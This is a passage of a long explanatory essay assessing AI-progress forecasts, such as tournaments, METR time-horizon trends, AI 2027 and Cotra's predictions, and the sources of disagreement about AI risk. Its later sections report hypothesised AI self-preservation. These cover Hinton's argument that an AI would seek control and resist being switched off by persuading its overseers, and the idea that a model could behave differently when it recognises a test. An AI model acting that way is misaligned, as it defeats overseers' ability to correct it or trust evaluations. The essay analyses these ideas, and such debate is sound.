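In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table shows what probability each group had given to the results that AI systems went on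 to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so no single row shows that a forecaster was wrong. Four unlikely results together are stronger evidence of error. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the questions aren't independent, because one new training technique can raise all four results, so the tournament is closer to one big surprise than to four.

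Knowing the field seems to have helped forecasters. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran similar contests between 2021 and 2023, and the results were in "the far right tail" of what forecasters expected. Sarma and colleagues write that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

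Yet across all 38 questions of the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and they didn't generally underestimate technological progress. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

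The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles. On the first test, the best score rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). At that pace, reaching a perfect score would have taken another 76 years, but OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024.

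The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2's 79%. Whether AI has "solved" ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup, but even 70.3% is a large increase from under 1% eight months earlier.

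Nobody could have predicted this in March by extending a trend line, because the scores were almost zero and showed no upward trend. When scores are that low, forecasters have to guess from the content of the test when they will start to rise. The history of the first ARC-AGI was at least a reason not to assume that a test on which models score nearly zero will stay hard for long.

### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

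The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, erred the other way. It described how AI might develop up to superintelligence and included figures that readers could check, such as a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The record had been 72%, and Claude Opus 4.1 raised it only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Even in December the best score was about 81%.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the starting point.

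When a group grades its own predictions, the result depends on how it averages them and which forecast it compares against. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Time horizons at 80% success were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's own timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error. The published curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon in August of that year was 25 minutes, as tdko pointed out at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that follows METR's results.

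In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). But it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed one on SWE-bench, and some older compute predictions. That may explain part of the improvement, so the two grades aren't good evidence that events have moved closer to the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

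### Too high, then too low

At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. He took seriously the possibility that far more reinforcement learning and larger training runs would bring an 8-hour time horizon by August, though this was not his central forecast. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, less than a third of that. Six months later, a model passed 8 hours.

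He concluded that progress would stay fairly steady and that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. He also lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from about 25% to about 15%. Many others also lengthened their timelines. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how expected dates for AGI moved earlier after the first reasoning models, then moved back in the second half of the year and ended up later than where they had started. The best measured horizon rose from about 2 hours to 12 between August and February.

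One commenter in tdko's thread went further that autumn and predicted that exponential growth in task length would soon bend into a sigmoid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had just scored 1 hour 53 minutes, a little behind GPT-5, and the commenter had also noticed it playing Pokémon worse. The commenter added that this was one data point and that the prediction might fail "very soon". It failed when Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached about 5 hours. University of Pennsylvania researchers used a fitted curve to forecast a plateau in February 2026, and that forecast also failed.

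### Cotra's 24 hours

In mid-January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at around 40.

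On 5 March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The table compares her forecasts with several trend lines:

| Method | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt's 170-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5 | 18 hours (28 on METR's newer tasks) |
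| Trend since 2019, as Cotra read it | just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's January median | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2023, METR's original tasks (165 days) | 26 hours |
| Trend since 2023, METR's January 2026 tasks (131 days) | 40 hours |
| Cotra's March guess | over 100 hours |
| Best models, as reported in November | about 40 hours |

Her January median was close to the faster trend's projection for the tasks METR was then using. Two weeks later, METR published the new tasks and the 131-day doubling time, and the projection based on them has been the most accurate. But the November figure depends on estimated task times, so it isn't precise enough to show whether a forecast of 40 hours was more accurate than one of 30.

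Cotra may have judged her January forecast too harshly. The top of its range was 40 hours, and she had given about a one-in-five chance of exceeding that. Her March guess, which relied heavily on a single model with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, currently looks less accurate than the January forecast.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has also been roughly right. She expected 169 by the end of December, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by the autumn, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. She underestimated scores on FrontierMath, one of the tests that feed into the index. She expected a model with an index of 169 to score about 80% on the first three tiers, but Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June with an index only slightly above 162.

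### Have experts done better than a ruler?

On the 2022 tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the questions concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that move slowly, which favours such rules. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the four AI results.

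A survey for 2025 gives a fairer idea of how people do on AI alone over one year. The median answers of its 421 respondents were mostly good, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows:

| Benchmark | Score given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
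| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks remarkably accurate, but some respondents made their predictions after OpenAI announced o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the announcement came between those dates. OpenAI reported that o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%, and its SWE-bench score was 72%. People who answered after the announcement therefore had a much smaller change left to forecast. Cotra, who answered a week before it, underestimated the FrontierMath score and overestimated the scores on nearly every other benchmark.

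Respondents' forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, possibly because, according to their explanations, some described how hard the tasks looked without extending the existing trend, and others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. On SWE-bench, respondents forecast scores that were too high because of arguments that all seem sound, such as that companies train hard for this test. Judgment made the forecast worse in both cases, though Epoch AI had explanations from only a few dozen people.

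The respondents were not typical. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half was no more accurate than those who expected such machines later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey in January. That survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, and its questions resolve at the end of this month.

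Over one or two years, trend lines have done about as well as expert judgment. Which trend a forecaster chose has mattered more than whether they used a trend or expert judgment. In January 2026, for example, a forecaster needed judgment to choose between a line that led to 20 hours and one that led to 40.

### Revenue, weddings and radiologists

People often say that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how much AI will change jobs and daily life. The claim about benchmarks fits 2021 and 2022 well but 2025 less well, when the survey was about right and the forecasts from Cotra and *AI 2027* were both too high.

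The other half fails badly for revenue. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from a stale starting figure, because the survey gave $4.7 billion but the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. It grew nearly fivefold. Not every forecast was too low. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026, and in March the best figure was $60 billion, according to a discussion of *How did Leo do?*.

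Survey respondents overestimated the public's reaction. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They underestimated one of the more serious risks, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did.

Forecasts that AI would take over whole jobs have mostly overestimated progress. The best-known example is Hinton's 2016 prediction that hospitals would not need radiologists in five years. In late 2024 he told Valence's audience that he had meant only the reading of scans, and that he thought he had said "five years, maybe ten". He admitted to being off by a factor of two or three. He now predicted that within perhaps ten years an AI would read almost all scans and a doctor would check them. That would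 be 2034, 18 years after the original remark, which puts his five-year forecast off by a factor of more than three and a half. The new forecast is also weaker, because a doctor would still be involved.

Company leaders made similar forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots smarter than people, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of all code. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 to expect AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*. AI is well on the way to that level in mathematics, but Anthropic also listed biology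 and engineering.

Cotra's ten less numerical forecasts for 2026 show the same unevenness within one year. She paired an easier task, which she gave an 80% chance, with a harder one at 20% in each of five areas. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored them in August:

- **Mathematics:** well ahead. Several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem. AI had also settled more than a dozen open questions, though critics doubted it could write the papers well enough for a top journal.
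- **Games:** a bit ahead. Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but no AI had matched top players at Slay the Spire 2, a harder strategy game.
- **Video and game design:** roughly on track or slightly ahead, with the harder tasks still out of reach.
- **Organising events:** a children's party was unclear, and a wedding for 100 guests was "very clearly far from" done.

Overall, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she noted that being easy to specify also makes them easier for AI.

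The errors seem to depend on how much of a job AI must do well before anyone benefits. A company will pay for AI that does a third of an employee's work, so revenue can grow quickly while the employee stays. A hospital can't dismiss its radiologists until AI, or someone else, does everything they do. A couple using AI to plan a wedding would need it to get the whole plan right, including the caterer, the venue and the seating. This would explain why forecasters have underestimated revenue and overestimated the replacement of workers, but the explanation rests on a handful of cases, several of which are famous because the forecasts were wrong.

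### A five-year forecast that came out well

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He worked through one year at a time, asking what developers would do next with what they already had. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed his predictions with him. Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, systems of agents that check each other's work, and capable AI assistants arriving in 2026. His estimate of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users was too low.

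He also expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps, and new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. Neither happened. He predicted that the US would restrict chip sales to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

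This is one of the few detailed five-year forecasts of AI that anyone can now check, and it is impressive. But people went back to it because it turned out well. If a hundred people each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right, and those three would get the attention. People still repeat Hinton's prediction about radiologists for the opposite reason, because it makes a good story about an expert who was wrong. Forecasts that were slightly off don't get attention for either reason.

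Complete records are more useful than selected examples. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a stated probability for each forecast, nobody can tell whether the 48% hit rate reflects bold predictions or poor ones.

Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of accuracy over five. If the best horizon at the end of 2026 is 40 hours, Cotra's forecast of 24 will be too low by a factor of 1.7. If growth kept exceeding her assumption by as much every year, the error after five years would be a factor of 13. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term judgment to trust, but they found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. The tournament's next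 large set of questions resolves in 2030, and Hinton's five-year projection can't be scored until May 2028.

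## Why does the same trend alarm some researchers and not others?

How much AI alarms someone depends on when they expect it to reach a given level of ability and on what they think would happen then. These judgments are separate, so an investor who expects AI to outperform most professionals by 2030 may look forward to it, while a parent who expects the same in 2060 may fear for their children. Better measurements won't necessarily lead people to agree. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) noted "significant disagreement" even about what measurements of AI's research ability imply.

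### Arrival dates from 2028 to 2057

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters whether and when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

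Removing that assumption moves the experts' date back by several years:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column multiplies the middle one by 80%. The result is only approximate, because the figures are medians of different people's answers, but it puts the overall chance at 50% around 2057.

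Other forecasters give dates only a few years away. The AI Futures Project's median dates for an AI that fully automates a company's coding were mid-2028 and mid-2030 in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made them slightly earlier. That milestone covers one occupation, while the panel's covers all of them, including lawyers, psychotherapists and sales managers, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the panel's date by decades. Panellists also had to forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so they were predicting opinions as well as technology. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report on the panel after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

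Different milestones explain only part of the gap, because the typical expert on the panel expected the trend to slow. The panel also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The record was then 1.5 hours, so reaching eight would take 2.4 doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen around September 2027. The median expert said 2030, which implies one doubling every 18 to 23 months. Superforecasters said 2028.

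The experts' forecasts look too cautious so far. Their median forecast for the record at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Reports from November imply a record of 7 to 10 hours, so AI may already have passed the experts' 2030 milestone, more than three years early. AI could still take until 2050 to outperform people in every desk job, but panellists who answer that question again will have a reason to choose earlier dates.

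These dates don't indicate how worried the panellists are. Superforecasters gave the earlier date, yet 69.8% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Experts also took seriously the possibility of a very large impact, giving on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture has.

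### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Two surveys from August 2026 show people starting from a similar view of the present and ending up far apart. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled expert. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but not on what it would be able to do by 2030:

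| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among workers |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

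The third row comes from a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). According to the summary, the researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest share of that gap.

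Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups probably differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. The column *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Someone who mostly sees AI in daily use has little reason to expect a Nobel-level discovery in four years.

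Employees may be better informed, since they work with frontier models every day. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company, and employees gain financially if their company succeeds. The survey also treated the groups differently. Adults could answer "don't know", as 12% to 21% did on each question, and the researchers left those answers out. If they had counted them, the 39% figure would have been between 31% and 34%. A repeat survey of 7,613 adults in September found 44%, so public opinion may also be changing.

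### Five premises

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a short summary of the ideas that his team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, began to investigate in 2019: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Spelled out for someone looking at a chart of AI progress, the case for alarm needs roughly these premises:

1. The trend continues.
2. It leads to general ability, and not only to higher scores on tests.
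3. That ability quickly turns into power in the world.
4. People may be unable to control the systems that have it.
5. There is too little time to prepare.

Modest disagreements about each premise in an argument can multiply into a huge disagreement about its conclusion. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six premises, including that developers could build such systems by then and that making them safe would be much harder than making them useful. His estimates were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. (He later raised the total to more than 10%.) Someone who halved each of these six estimates would get 0.08%, which is 64 times lower.

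Few people now reject the first premise outright, although limits on money, power or chips could still slow the trend before 2030. Most serious disagreement is about the other four premises.

### Climbing trees to reach the moon

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that progress on particular tasks leads to general intelligence. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* lists four mistakes that have made AI researchers overconfident, the first of which is to assume that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, called this the first-step fallacy. Researchers would describe an impressive program as a first step towards human intelligence without knowing whether further steps in that direction would get there. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming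 that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

If a monkey tried to reach the moon by climbing taller and taller trees, a chart of the heights it reached would rise until about 115 metres, where the tallest trees end. Nothing in the chart would show that reaching the moon takes a rocket.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, makes a similar argument about language models. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text alone can't produce human-level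 intelligence. But blind children grow up just as intelligent with far less visual data, which is a problem for his argument.

He has also offered a mathematical argument. If a model makes a fatal error with probability *e* at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With a 1% error rate per step, the model completes 100 steps 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so long answers seem hopeless.

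The formula is correct, but it supports a different conclusion if the error rate per step, *e*, keeps falling. The model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. If the error rate fell by the same percentage each month, task length would grow exponentially, which is the pattern METR has measured. Agents also run their code, notice when it fails and fix it, so many errors no longer cause the whole task to fail.

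The best reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that the systems have changed. Dreyfus criticised programs built for one purpose, and nobody could turn a chess program into a translator by improving it. The models of 2026 are general-purpose, and successive versions have improved at programming, mathematics and law together. This makes a continuum much more plausible than it was in 1970, but it doesn't prove that the continuum extends to judgment, where METR's few tests found models much weaker.

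The trend could continue even if LeCun is right about language models. Reasoning models already depend on more than predicting text, and the trend line includes results from any method. LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible and is trying to build it. Rejecting the second premise changes the method he expects to work, and probably the date, but he still faces the later questions about power and control.

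### Clinical trials and power stations

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the third premise most. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without acting on their own. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories saw most of the productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned them around small electric motors.

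Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that anyone who had moved towards their position because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society can change only as quickly as people and organisations do.

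Kapoor and his colleagues explain the disagreement with a four-quadrant chart. Its axes show how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. People in one corner think superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. They include many AI company leaders and, surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI development as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner want technology to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and his colleagues have founded a research organisation, STABL, for the corner where people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

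Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. They ask how trials could become faster, which they think many sceptics fail to do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

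Obstacles like these slow down people who need permission, such as a drug company seeking a regulator's approval, but not someone using AI to break into a hospital's computers. An AI company also doesn't have to wait for lawyers or doctors to adopt its models before using them to build better ones. Anthropic says AI that fully designs its own successor is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If that happened, little might change outside the company until it had a far more capable system to release.

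Slow institutions are also slow to protect themselves. A health service that takes ten years to adopt AI diagnosis won't replace its doctors overnight, but it may take as long to secure its computers against AI-assisted attacks. Kapoor and colleagues recognise this, which is why they want to reform institutions and call resilience the most neglected defence. Their position is a strong reason to doubt sudden economic upheaval, but a weaker reason to relax about misuse or loss of control.

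### Babies, mothers and jet engines

Hinton's main fear is that people will lose control of AI. He argues that an AI system able to plan will set itself intermediate goals, and that gaining more control is a useful one for almost any task. The system would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't finish its task. If it is cleverer than the people in charge, it may be able to talk them out of switching it off. The only example Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and it took a great deal of evolution to give the baby that control. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within 30 years.

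LeCun replies that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. Humans want status because they evolved as a social species, whereas engineers can choose a machine's objectives and build in limits. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving one design after another.

Hinton's argument doesn't require a wish to dominate, however, because control can help a system achieve even a harmless goal. Developers also shape a model's goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, and then test the result. Unlike a jet engine on a test stand, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

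Hinton's comparison with babies has weaknesses too. People often control those who know more than they do. Company boards dismiss brilliant executives, and elected politicians command generals who understand war far better. They do this through laws, budgets and rivals who watch each other, and developers could similarly use one AI system to check another. It is unclear whether this would work if the overseers couldn't follow the work at all, and the history of boards and generals offers little guidance. Researchers who doubt Hinton's premise can still see danger. Archer and Suhendra (2026) add in the subtitle of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that AI systems "still pose risks".

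People who take all five premises seriously can still disagree about the odds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and is unsure whether its institutions are mature enough, but he believes people can prevail and warns against "doomerism". When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high", according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Nate Soares, who writes as So8res and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people who build such a technology must do everything they can to change the circumstances that make them race.

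### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

To find out where such disagreements come from, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would most change their minds. The institute published the study in 2024, and a version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

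Eight weeks changed little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
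| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

As the third row shows, both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work this century. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of such AI gives a rough 23% chance of catastrophe once it exists for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Disagreement about whether AI would become that capable by 2100 therefore explains almost none of the gap. The sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming people and AI running the world. They also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, that AI systems would less often develop dangerous goals, and that society would respond better.

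Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. But the groups had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

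One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects and many common measures of AI progress were even weaker cruxes. Better trend lines would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement among these 22 people.

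Even a dramatic finding might not narrow the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. In an invented example, METR finds such abilities, and a concerned participant goes from 20% to 24% while a sceptic goes from 0.12% to 0.6%. The sceptic's estimate has risen fivefold, but the gap has grown from about 20 percentage points to 23. The ratio between the two estimates has fallen from 167 to 40. The institute measured the gap in percentage points, and by that measure it can narrow much only if the concerned group becomes less worried.

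The study was limited. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and it took place before reasoning models existed. One reader of the institute's post suggested an explanation for the finding about arguments with several steps. Sceptics can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to convince a group of proven forecasters is a bad sign. Both points are reasonable. One reason to doubt the second is that superforecasters have been slow to believe in AI progress before, and their expertise is in forecasting, not AI.

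### Fifteen per cent and one per cent

Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, have studied the same charts and both give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the work of a whole research team by 2031. Anna thinks there is a 30% chance of disaster if that happens, while Ben thinks the chance is 2%. Multiplying each figure by 50% puts the chance of this kind of disaster at 15% for Anna and 1% for Ben.

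They could spend years arguing about the trend without settling this:

| Chance of reaching that level by 2031 | Anna's chance of disaster | Ben's chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 15% | 1% |
| 90% | 27% | 1.8% |

Even if Ben became 90% sure of the trend and Anna fell to 10%, Anna would still be more worried. A new METR measurement can move them between rows, but only evidence about control, misuse or how governments respond can move them between columns.

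Dates do affect the columns in one way. Anna might think that the danger is 30% if such AI arrives in 2031 but only 10% if it arrives in 2050, because researchers would have 19 more years to learn how to control it. Faster progress would then alarm her for two reasons: such AI would be more likely to arrive soon, and it would be more dangerous if it did. The second reason depends on the fifth premise, too little time.

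### Fourteen months of warning

If progress is exponential, the time left before AI reaches some threshold is

warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

Suppose a government is worried about AI that can do month-long projects of 160 hours, and the best models can manage 10 hours. They are at one sixteenth of the threshold, which is four doublings away:

| Present level | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
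|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the threshold | 14 months left | 28 months left |
| 1/8 | 11 | 21 |
| 1/4 | 7 | 14 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 7 |

The problem looks distant at one sixteenth, so a minister can reasonably have other priorities. By the time everyone can see it coming, at a half, less than four months remain at the faster rate.

Lawmakers often need years to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. At that speed, legislators who wanted a law in force before models could do 160-hour tasks would have had to begin when models could do tasks of about three hours on the slower trend, or about five minutes on the faster one. A programmer who saw a model finish a five-minute task would have been unlikely to call for emergency legislation.

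Governments can move much faster when they have to. The US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package in March 2020, about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. But by then people were dying, and the package mostly handed out money. A law that depends on tests not yet designed or inspectors not yet trained can't be ready in two weeks.

The calculation also assumes that danger begins at the threshold on the chart. The gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work would leave more time, and slow adoption could add years. But if AI speeds up its own development, the doubling time will shrink, and there will be less warning than the table shows.

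### Acting on a doubtful projection

The usual argument for preparing anyway is that wrongly waiting would be a worse mistake than wrongly preparing. A government that prepares will have wasted some money if AI progress stalls, but one that waits may have no second chance if progress continues. On this view, a projection only has to be likely enough to justify the cost of preparing, even if it isn't reliable.

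How likely depends on the measure. A measure is worth taking if the chance of disaster is higher than

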